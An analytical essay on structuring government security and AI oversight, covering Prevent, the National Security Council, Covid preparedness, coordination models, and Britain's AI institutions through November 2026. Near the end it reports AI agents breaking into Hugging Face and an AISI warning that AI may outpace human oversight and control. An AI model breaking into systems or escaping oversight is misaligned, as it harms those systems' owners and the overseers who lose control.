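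William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for the government in 2023, had almost the opposite complaint. He thought Prevent paid too little attention to Islamist ideology and too often treated people as victims in need of support. The government accepted all his recommendations. Several human rights groups had boycotted the review because they did not consider him impartial.

The murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024 exposed a different weakness. Teachers had referred the killer to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. Officials closed the case each time, partly because he was interested in violence but had no clear ideology. A later review found that they had closed it too early. He did not fit the problem Prevent was set up to address, and no other service took full responsibility for him. A specialist AI unit could similarly dismiss worrying incidents that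 officials refer to it if it defines its remit too narrowly.

### The National Security Council

CONTEST covers only terrorism. In May 2010 the new prime minister, David Cameron, set up a National Security Council to cover security as a whole. The prime minister chairs this Cabinet committee, and senior ministers attend, often with the heads of the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A National Security Adviser, who works directly for the prime minister, leads its secretariat in the Cabinet Office.

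The secretariat prepares the council's agendas, tries to resolve disagreements between departments and checks that policies take their interests into account. It also runs the government's response to emergencies. It grew from just over 100 staff in 2013 to more than 233 by 2025.

The council's staff can also offer some money through the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work on high-priority threats across government and had £1 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the government put the fund's budget for the next few years at about £820 million a year, and planned to transfer some £250 million a year to the foreign and defence ministries for peacekeeping and similar commitments (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The fund is small compared with the defence budget, but it can pay for joint projects that no department would fund alone.

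Joe Devanny and Josh Harris studied the council in 2014 for the Institute for Government, a think tank, and King's College London. They thought it had improved on earlier arrangements, largely because ministers and officials met regularly with the prime minister in the chair. They found it less good at long-term strategy because urgent matters took up much of its time.

Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy was much harsher in September 2021. It concluded from the pandemic and the Taliban's capture of Kabul that the council and its supporting officials were inadequate to their task. It also criticised a plan for Boris Johnson to spend about 65% less time in the council's meetings. This is a serious complaint because the prime minister's presence gives the council most of its authority. The council has no basis in statute, so a prime minister can also replace it at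 will, as Liz Truss did in September 2022. Rishi Sunak restored it the following month.

Spreading security work across government has also made it harder for Parliament to oversee. From 2018 the government gave more of this work to departments with little experience of it, such as those for business and education. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the only committee of Parliament with regular access to secret material, has no formal authority over the security work of these departments, and the committees that do oversee it cannot routinely see such material. In the United States, by contrast, too many committees share oversight of the Department of Homeland Security.

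The government cut the staff allocation for the Intelligence and Security Committee's office from about 15 in 2013 to nine in 2024, while the Home Office's security group, one of the bodies the committee oversees, grew from just over 500 staff to 1,229. Ministers have since promised the committee more people and money.

### Why was Britain unprepared for Covid-19?

The National Security Council once had a subcommittee of ministers for threats, hazards and resilience, whose subjects included pandemics. The government abolished it in July 2019, six months before doctors found the first British cases of Covid-19.

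Britain generally names a "lead government department" for emergencies. For a pandemic this was the Department of Health and Social Care, while the Cabinet Office was responsible for preparedness across government. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own arrangements, and many boards, agencies and local groups took part in the planning.

Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her first report on 18 July 2024. In her statement in the inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she refers to "serious errors on the part of the State". According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital and ambulance trusts, she found that the system was inefficient, had fundamental gaps and tended to work in silos. She wanted fewer bodies with clearer roles. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*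 reports that she also judged the lead department model "not appropriate" for emergencies that affect the whole of society.

A health ministry can order vaccines and prepare hospitals, but Covid-19 also closed schools, shut businesses and left millions of people unable to work. Other departments had the staff and expertise to deal with those problems, but many had not planned for them. The government had prepared mainly for influenza and had given little thought to how to stop a new disease from spreading.

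Officials knew about some of the weaknesses. In October 2016 they rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020 they had completed eight. Some of the work had stopped because the government moved staff to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

CONTEST also relied on a lead department, so that model alone cannot explain the failure. One important difference is that ministers had to deal with terrorism constantly. In July 2007 Gordon Brown told Parliament that the authorities were dealing with 30 known plots and about 2,000 suspects. A home secretary who met the police and MI5 every week would soon hear if a department was causing trouble. Pandemic planners could go years without a serious test, and a minister who moved their staff elsewhere would probably face no consequences before leaving office. Terrorist attacks in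 Britain have also been local, whereas a pandemic strains every department at once.

General-purpose AI has features of both terrorism and pandemics. Criminals use it for fraud and hacking often enough to keep ministers interested. But a pandemic that someone started with its help, or the simultaneous failure of several banks, would be rare and would involve most of the government. A lead unit in one ministry might deal well with hacking and still leave the country unprepared for either disaster.

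### What the Inquiry recommended, and what followed

Hallett made ten recommendations. The first was for each of the four governments to have a single committee of senior ministers, chaired by the government's leader or deputy leader, to prepare for such emergencies. A single group of senior officials from across departments would carry out the committee's policy. She also wanted a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024).

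Her last recommendation was an independent body, set up by law, to advise the governments and assess how well they had prepared. Officials who report to ministers have little reason to announce that a plan is out of date, especially if updating it would be expensive. An independent body could announce it, and could check a few years later whether they had updated the plan.

All four governments replied by the Inquiry's deadline in January 2025. The UK government reported that it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, opened its risk assessment to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, chaired the committee at first, although Hallett had asked for the prime minister or their deputy to do so. In autumn 2025 the government held a large pandemic exercise called Pegasus.

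These steps are useful, but they all depend on ministers staying interested. A prime minister can abolish the new committee as easily as the government abolished its predecessor in 2019, and officials can hold a good exercise and then neglect most of its lessons, as they did after Cygnus. Closing an independent statutory body would take another act of Parliament, and ministers would have to defend that decision in public.

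## When does theory favour centralising, and when dividing?

Centralising tends to work better when ministries' policies have to fit together closely and the centre can find out what each ministry knows. Dividing tends to work better when conditions differ a lot between fields, or when a second body would notice threats that the first missed. The reforms after 2001 are not enough to show which works better, because so much else changed at the same time. Two simple models make these conditions more precise.

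### Two ministries and one mismatch

Suppose that a health ministry and a finance ministry each decide how strict a test an AI model must pass before hospitals or banks may use it. The ideal strictness is t1 for hospitals and t2 for banks, where 0 is the long-run average and positive numbers are stricter. The two figures are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. The ministries choose the levels d1 and d2, and the country's loss is

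(d1 − t1)² + (d2 − t2)² + k(d1 − d2)²

The first two terms measure how badly each rule suits its own field. The third measures the loss when the rules do not match, for example because developers have to test the same model in two ways. A larger k means a mismatch matters more.

If each ministry considers only its own needs, the first sets d1 = t1 and the second sets d2 = t2. The first two terms of the loss are then zero, leaving k(t1 − t2)². Because t1 and t2 are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, here 2, so the expected loss is 2k.

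A single rule for both fields, fixed at the average of 0, removes the third term instead. This leaves t1² + t2², which averages 2 for any k.

A centre that knows both t1 and t2 can do better than either. To find the smallest loss, we differentiate the formula with respect to d1 and d2 and set each result to zero:

- d1 − t1 + k(d1 − d2) = 0
- d2 − t2 − k(d1 − d2) = 0

Adding the two equations gives d1 + d2 = t1 + t2, so the centre keeps the average strictness that the ministries would have chosen. Subtracting the second from the first gives d1 − d2 = (t1 − t2)/(1 + 2k), so the centre narrows the gap between their levels of strictness. Substituting these into the formula gives a loss of k(t1 − t2)²/(1 + 2k), or 2k/(1 + 2k) on average.

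| Arrangement | Expected loss | k = 2 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ministry suits itself | 2k | 4 | 0.5 |
| One uniform rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully informed centre | 2k/(1 + 2k) | 0.8 | 0.33 |

For example, suppose that hospitals need a level of 1, banks need −1, and k is 2. The centre would set levels of 0.2 and −0.2, for a loss of 1.6. The loss would be 2 under the uniform rule and 8 if the ministries acted alone.

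When k is 2, the informed centre saves 3.2 on average compared with ministries that each choose what suits them best, which could justify a lot of disruption. When k is 0.25, it saves only 0.17, and setting up the centre could easily cost more. The uniform rule does better than separate ministries only when k is above 1. This matters because a centre that knows little about hospitals and banks may well apply one rule to both.

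k will vary between AI problems. It is probably high for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, since one lenient ministry could undo the work of the others. It is probably low for deciding how teachers may use chatbots and how banks may use them.

### What will the ministries tell the centre?

An informed centre can never do worse than the other two arrangements, because it could always make the same decisions. But it usually learns t1 and t2 from the ministries, which may slant their reports. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models this problem in a company with two divisions. Its formula for the total loss is the same as the one above, with each division bearing half the loss from mismatch.

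Each manager in the model knows only his own division's conditions and cares more about his own division's results than the other's. He can report whatever he likes without penalty, and nobody can check what he reports. The head of the company wants the best combined result but cannot commit to using the reports in a particular way.

If k is 2, a ministry that cares only about its own results and needs a level of 1 would like the centre to believe that it needs 1.5, because it expects the centre to compromise. Officials at the centre know this and discount what they hear, so the ministry can credibly convey only a rough range. That range gets wider the further the ministry's needs are from the average, so the centre learns least precisely about the ministry with the most unusual needs.

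Ministries slant what they tell a centre more as the harm from mismatch (k) rises, because the centre then gives less weight to local conditions. Ministries that decide for themselves exaggerate to each other even more than they would to a centre, but they do so less as k rises, because each has more reason to listen to the other.

The next table applies the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to ministries that care only about themselves. It assumes that all values of t1 and t2 within a fixed range are equally likely.

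| Arrangement | k = 2 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each ministry ignores the cost of mismatch | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Each bears half the cost, but they never talk | 1.50 | 0.42 |
| Each bears half the cost, and they talk before deciding | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| A centre decides after hearing slanted reports | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| A fully informed centre decides | 0.80 | 0.33 |

With slanted reports, the centre performs slightly better when k is 2 and slightly worse when k is 0.25, and the two arrangements perform equally well when k is about 0.4. These differences are small compared with the fall from 4 to 1.5 when ministries bear some of the loss from mismatch. A government that cannot create a good centre could therefore still gain a lot by making ministers answer for the clashes they cause.

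If the ministries care a fair amount about each other's results, dividing is better at any k, because they coordinate quite well by themselves while a centre still loses some of their information. This holds when each ministry puts less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight on its own results and the rest on the other's. Again, the difference can be tiny. With a weight of 60% on its own results and a k of 2, the loss is 0.839 if the ministries decide and 0.843 if the centre does.

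Two companies' histories fit this fairly well. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits however the rest of the company did, and some could gain by acting against the company's interests. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, later set up committees where the divisions' engineers exchanged ideas, but left the decisions to the divisions. The company also introduced a bonus based partly on its total profit, which Sloan thought was almost as important as the committees. In the early 1990s BP split its exploration business into almost 50 largely independent units, whose leaders at first concentrated on their own results. BP then formed groups of unit leaders and began to promote people partly for helping other units. The Goldwater-Nichols Act used promotion in a similar way in the American armed forces.

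These are only illustrations. In 2008 the three economists knew of no statistical study that had tested such predictions.

Some of the model's assumptions also bias the comparison towards centralising or dividing. It assumes the ministries decide simultaneously, but if one can act first, it will follow its own preferences more closely because the other has to adjust. Centralising is then better if the ministries are at all self-interested and mismatched decisions do enough harm. This seems relevant to Washington, where the National Security Agency decides which AI models count as covered frontier models before other agencies can act on them.

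However, the model assumes that the centre wants what is best for everyone. Alonso and colleagues say that a somewhat biased centre would give similar results, as long as its aims were a mixture of the two divisions' aims. But the leaders of a merged department may have their own priority, as the Department of Homeland Security's leaders did with terrorism. An agency with other duties could then do worse than the table suggests.

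The centre could also collect its own evidence. A ministry will find it harder to exaggerate how dangerous a model is for hospitals if the centre has tested the model itself.

### When two bodies do the same job

Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a plain-language account of the same research, begins with the American debate over whether to create a director of national intelligence. A supporter in Congress wanted better coordination, but Joe Galloway, a military consultant to a newspaper chain, thought that "a certain amount of competition and independence is a good thing" in intelligence. The model above does not capture his point, because its two ministries have different jobs and neither can catch the other's mistakes.

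Martin Landau's 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* makes a classic case for overlap. It begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could use other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought that some duplication in government made organisations reliable, though reformers usually treat it as waste. He argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

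Suppose a body misses 20% of real threats. If a second body is equally good and its mistakes are independent, only 4% of threats (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, so adding the second body removes four-fifths of the failures.

But their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose that a shared blind spot makes both bodies miss the same 10% of threats. Each still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the rest, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both miss a threat is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%. A third similar body would reduce this only to 10.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%.

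Backup systems on airliners can also fail together. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a flight over Iowa and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, which engineers had considered practically impossible. More than a hundred people died. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, argues that because regulators rely on redundancy, they predict imperfectly how much it helps in practice.

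The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center failed in this way before the attempted bombing of the flight to Detroit, when both missed the connection. Two agencies overseeing AI might share a blind spot because they rely on the same company's safety report, use the same benchmark or search their files with the same model. A government that pays for a second opinion should therefore check that it is based on different evidence.

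#### More alarms, and more false ones

Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that people in organisations can accept bad ideas as well as reject good ones. Adding a second body that can raise the alarm on its own reduces missed threats but increases false alarms.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 warnings about the misuse of AI models, ten are real. Each body misses 20% of the real threats and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless cases.

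| Who can raise the alarm | Real threats found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 8 | About 500 |
| Either of two independent bodies | 9.6 | About 974 |
| Two independent bodies, only if both agree | 6.4 | About 25 |

The second body finds 1.6 more threats but raises about 474 more false alarms. With the blind spot described above, it would find only 0.9 more threats. Whether adding the second body is worthwhile depends on what follows an alarm. If an analyst spends an hour on each one, the extra work seems small compared with the benefit of stopping an attack with a pathogen. But if every alarm forces a company to withdraw a model that hospitals use, 474 more of them would do serious harm. It may be sensible to let either body start an inquiry, but to require both to agree before the government takes drastic action.

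Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, use organisational economics to examine two errors that American intelligence made within a few years. It missed a threat when it failed to prevent the September 2001 attacks, and it raised a false alarm when it wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. A reform that responds to one kind of error can easily make the other more likely. In 2002 officials at the State Department and the Energy Department disputed parts of the case about Iraq's nuclear programme. They were right on those points, but the agencies' joint assessment followed the majority. Several bodies had examined the evidence, but the government would have had to give the dissenters' doubts more weight to benefit from them.

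#### Will the second body make an effort?

These calculations also assume that each body works as hard as it would alone, but officials may do less when they know someone else is looking. If the bodies' mistakes are independent, each would have to miss about 45% of threats before the pair became worse than one body that missed 20%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. With the shared blind spot, the pair would lose its advantage once each missed 40%. Two overlapping bodies can therefore still miss fewer threats than one even if each works much less hard, but the government has to pay two sets of staff.

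In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) builds a formal model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politician who supervises them. He finds that free-riding can make several agencies less effective than one. Giving several agencies the same job can help a politician whose aims differ from theirs, though it helps less if even one agency broadly shares the politician's aims. It can be unnecessary if the politician can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

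The case for a second AI body is stronger where ministers distrust all the existing ones, perhaps because those bodies seem too close to the industry. It is weaker where a prime minister can easily move the work elsewhere, as in Australia.

### Coordinating without merging

Overlap also raises costs for those who deal with the agencies. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of Chinese projects that private companies carry out jointly with the state, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that overlapping government bodies raised contractors' compliance costs, though not linearly. Large AI companies can afford lawyers to deal with each agency, but a small company that wants to sell one product to hospitals, banks and schools may not be able to.

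A government also has to decide whether to reduce overlap among the agencies, among their overseers or among both. *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) examines agencies and overseers together in the case of intelligence. In a later chapter, O'Connell observes that Congress moved the intelligence agencies from a decentralised, redundant arrangement towards a more unified one, but left its own oversight largely fragmented. Neither house had a primary oversight committee, and the appropriations, armed services and intelligence committees all kept significant power.

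That combination has some merit, because unified agencies have fewer rivals to expose their mistakes, which makes independent overseers more important. But overlapping committees can also free-ride on each other's work, and their members sit on several committees and have little time for each.

Governments can keep the useful part of an overlap and reduce the friction without a merger. Two American law professors, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, set out the main tools in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012):

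- Consultation: one agency asks another for its views before it decides, either by choice or because a statute requires it.
- Agreements: agencies write down who will do what and what information they will share.
- Joint policymaking: agencies write a rule or guidance together, while each keeps its own legal powers.
- Management by the president: the White House reviews agencies' plans, settles disputes and tells them to work together.

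Joint rules are the most demanding for the agencies and probably do the most to prevent mismatch. In 2010 the American environmental and road-safety agencies issued a joint rule on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. A car that burns less petrol emits less carbon dioxide, so separate rules could have forced manufacturers to design the same car for two conflicting targets. In the first model's terms, k was high, but the agencies could get much of the benefit of a centre by deciding together.

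Like coordinators without budget powers, these tools can fail because officials consult without changing anything or because a president loses interest. Still, all four are much cheaper and easier to reverse than a merger, so it seems reasonable to try them first when k is moderate.

Malta combines a central body with separate sector authorities. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a national technology regulator that oversees audits of software, including AI. The audits are voluntary unless another authority requires them in its own field. The financial regulator requires them for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the country's Covid-19 tracing app. Technical experts can stay in one body while officials who know banks or hospitals decide when an audit is needed. Malta therefore largely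 avoids having to choose between grouping officials by skill and grouping them by subject.

The chair and chief executive of the Maltese regulator are among the authors, so they have an interest in presenting the scheme well. They also designed it for narrower systems than today's models. They argue for regulating activities rather than the shared software that many applications use. But with general-purpose AI, much of the risk lies in that software. A flaw in one model could affect every sector, yet perhaps no sector authority would feel responsible for ordering an audit of the model itself.

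### What carries over from international bodies?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, climate and other treaties to weigh six considerations. They wrote about international institutions, so not all their conclusions apply to ministries under one government.

They give two arguments for centralising. The first is efficiency, which applies almost unchanged within a national government. Separate bodies have to hire the same scarce machine-learning experts, and small groups lack the resources to attend all their meetings. The second is political power, which also applies within a government but carries a risk. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. A strong AI ministry might likewise make a medicines regulator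 hesitate to act in its own field.

Their case against centralising is that central institutions can be slow to create and brittle afterwards. Slowness is mainly a problem with treaties. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a cut in tariffs, while the round of talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. A government with a firm majority can found a ministry much faster, though making it work as one organisation may take many years.

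Brittleness is as much a danger for a centralised ministry as for a centralised treaty body. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and if it fails, everything in its remit suffers. But dividing authority does not clearly protect against lobbying, because powerful companies can send people to every forum, while their critics often cannot.

The second argument against centralising is that a treaty can usually have wide membership or strict rules, but not both. This argument is weakest within a single country, because ministries must obey the law. But they can bargain over a law before it passes, as existing departments did over the CIA in 1947.

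Cihon and colleagues think the other two considerations depend on the design. One is "forum shopping", where governments or companies choose the institution that suits them best. This can also happen within one country. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it to a banking supervisor with a gentler reputation. Bank of America bought the failing company the next year. But campaigners can also use a second forum when the first is blocked, as opponents of landmines did when they left the slow United Nations talks and obtained a separate treaty.

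The last consideration is whether policies fit together. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged industry to use refrigerants that are also powerful greenhouse gases, and countries took almost 30 years to agree on a correction. A central body might have noticed the conflict sooner. But separate trade agreements grew into the World Trade Organization without a central plan, though this also took decades. Ministries should be able to correct such conflicts much faster, since they share a prime minister or president who can order them to.

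Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than leaving the work divided. They suggest that the founders of any such body provide for regular renegotiation or an expiry date, which would also suit a national AI body. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether the existing institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. A national audit office could ask ministries the same questions every year, and would be much more likely to get answers than anyone asking a collection of international organisations.

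## What has Britain done with its AI institutions since 2023?

Britain has reorganised its AI work repeatedly since 2023, most drastically when a new prime minister took office. In under four years it has had a technology department, two taskforces, a body that tests frontier models and, most recently, a Cabinet committee for AI. The testing body has lasted longest, though under four names and in two parts of government. The technology department lasted just over three years. Abolishing it in July 2026 brought AI strategy closer to the prime minister but split up much of the related work.

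### A department and a taskforce

From 2009 until early 2023, science policy belonged to the business department, while a small Office for Artificial Intelligence oversaw the national AI strategy. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which later absorbed the AI office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes the aim as bringing science and technology to Cabinet without filtering them through the priorities of a business, education or culture minister.

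In April 2023 Sunak also announced a taskforce on foundation models, another name for general-purpose AI. The government gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, according to the announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, the technology investor who led the taskforce, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

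By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK’s Frontier AI Taskforce* sets out its three tasks, which were to research safety, find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's capabilities. Safety research came first. The taskforce recruited from universities and the AI industry, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised its researchers deep access to their models. According to Computer Weekly, the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser joined its advisory board.

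### From taskforce to testing institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that people were learning to build powerful systems faster than they were learning to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand the systems better. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

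The AI Security Institute tests models before their public release, briefs policymakers and funds outside research. It describes itself as a start-up inside government. In mid-2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung could therefore take a worrying test result straight to the prime minister, but this link depended on one person holding two jobs. The institute is also fairly well funded. Its American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

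Access to models has been a bigger problem than money. Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* points out that in June 2026 American export controls cut AISI and other foreign users off from two Anthropic models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied, in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A British law giving AISI the right to test models might have helped in September, but not in June, because an American company has to obey American export controls.

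### More work for the department

Labour made DSIT the "digital centre" of government after winning the 2024 election. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* lists the teams DSIT took in, including the Government Digital Service, which runs central online services, and the Incubator for AI, which develops AI tools for the public sector. In January 2025 Matt Clifford became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's unpaid adviser on AI opportunities. He reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary, and the government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) describes his team as spanning their two offices.

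In June 2025, Starmer moved responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, to combine it with the expertise of the Government Digital Service (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*, statement to Parliament). The responsibility moved again 13 months later.

Opinions of the department's record differ. Tom Skinner, who had advised its ministers, credited it with recruiting world-class experts and setting up a £500 million unit to invest in British AI. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, complained of low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important areas. Computer Weekly also pointed to a long run of interim leaders and trouble getting other departments to cooperate. Most of these problems are common in young organisations. DSIT had about half the five to seven years that American auditors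 allowed for the Homeland Security merger, and it took on major new duties in its second year.

### Where the pieces went in July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT as he formed his government. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, appeared two days later. The table draws on that fact sheet, a more detailed list in Computer Weekly that came from an internal document, and reporting by the business magazine Raconteur.

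| Work | New home | Senior minister |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, use of AI across the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Louise Haigh |
| Government Digital Service and its Incubator for AI, cyber security, telecoms, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy |
| Research funding, the space agency, intellectual property, support for innovative firms | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds |
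| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | Split between the Cabinet Office and the business department | Haigh and Reynolds |

The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet combines the prime minister's staff in London and Manchester with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Cabinet. Official accounts differ on whether AISI belongs to it. The fact sheet puts the institute in the Cabinet Office, while a press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, puts it in the new office. This may matter little in practice, since the two offices overlap and Haigh has a senior role in both.

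Two of the new boundaries look awkward. The Cabinet Office leads on the use of AI in public services, but the Incubator, which builds tools for those services, now answers to the culture secretary. Cyber policy also moved to the culture department, which separated it from AI security for the first time, according to The Record. If another model like Claude Mythos Preview appeared, AISI would be responsible for the model and the culture department for the threat it posed to networks.

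#### Who leads the AI Taskforce?

The new office also houses an AI Taskforce, which directs and carries out the government's AI strategy. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. But according to the press release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, will "lead" it. The taskforce is in Haigh's part of government and reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant. Coleman and Lawrence write that Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, runs it day to day.

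Vallance's line to the prime minister should help when a department refuses to cooperate. It is less clear who the department should deal with, or who would answer to Parliament if the strategy failed.

The government again named the Vaccine Taskforce as its model. The 2023 taskforce started with £100 million and a focus on safety research, whereas the new one is meant to improve public services and spread growth. Its launch announcement mentioned neither a budget nor any power to direct other departments. Coleman and Lawrence argue that the new taskforce needs both.

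Narayan's own post is also split. He is a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, under a more senior minister in each. He attends Cabinet without being a full member, but still ranks higher than any previous British AI minister. Neither department has the Government Digital Service, which Dunlop objects to in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. His position is therefore much like that of the American coordinators.

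### Was the break-up a mistake?

The government abolished DSIT on the grounds that technology is part of every sector. Baroness Smith, the government's leader in the House of Lords, said that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of future industry, culture and public services. The government treated AI as an exception because its scale called for a strategy from the centre of government.

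Spreading technology policy across government is a reasonable idea, since DSIT kept many technology experts apart from the officials who knew factories, hospitals and schools. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, saw merit in it but feared that policy would become fragmented. However, the idea does not explain some of the moves well. The Government Digital Service works for every department, so it is hard to see why it belongs with culture and sport.

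The best defence concerns science. In *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, Hillman (2026), who runs a higher education think tank and once advised the minister for universities and science, recalls that research did quite well inside the business department between 2009 and 2023 because a large department carries more weight in Cabinet. He also expects any departmental boundaries to be imperfect and thinks the quality of ministers matters more. Against this, Raconteur cites Institute for Government research on the large Department of Trade and Industry that Edward Heath created in 1970. Later governments broke up such departments partly because the bigger sectors crowded out the smaller ones.

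Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government called DSIT's abolition a mistake. She accepted that the department had little influence at first and that taking on digital government caused it trouble. But it had overcome the worst of these problems, and its officials could consider AI alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure AI needs and the government's own digital services. Now three departments with wider responsibilities have to agree on these things. She thought that if Burnham doubted DSIT's effectiveness, he should have given it more support.

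She also doubts that moving AI to the centre will get more of the public sector to use it, since the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. Ball, however, remembers the service, founded in 2011, as having considerable early success because the Cabinet Office's authority let it push reluctant departments. Both may be right about different years. If so, a place at the centre is useful while senior ministers are willing to back the unit in disputes, and much less useful afterwards.

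#### What does a reorganisation cost?

The Institute for Government puts the upfront cost of a new department at £15 million or more, according to Raconteur, and thinks lost productivity costs far more. Some costs are obvious, such as new computer systems. Others build up slowly, for example when officials who now work side by side expect the same pay. Dunlop writes that the total can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. These general estimates don't measure the cost of ending DSIT, which mostly enlarged existing departments. They do suggest that a badly run reorganisation could cost as much as the £100 million that launched the first taskforce.

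Delay may matter more in a field that changes this quickly. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. On 6 August, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that ministers had still not confirmed which teams would go where, or which minister would be responsible for what. Onwurah had written to all three departments to ask. She cited OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face that summer as a reason somebody needed to be accountable.

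Experts can also leave. Hogarth, now AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. He has an interest in protecting his institute, but the risk is real for a body whose staff could earn much more at the companies they test.

In 2010, the Institute for Government suggested a safeguard: prime ministers should keep such changes separate from reshuffles and wait for a vote in Parliament before carrying out large ones. Burnham made his announcement while appointing his Cabinet.

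### The events of 30 November 2026

AI did not seem to be a priority for Burnham when he took office. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he later told MPs, on 30 November, that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister who attends Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' other committees.

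The day before, Burnham had received a letter from AISI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the passages he read aloud. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. AISI believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, AISI also warned that signs of such self-improvement might appear only once it had begun.

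A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had made the subject more urgent in the last full week of November. The government took some services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. He said payments were continuing and there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen. Investigators had not identified the attacker. Burnham also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

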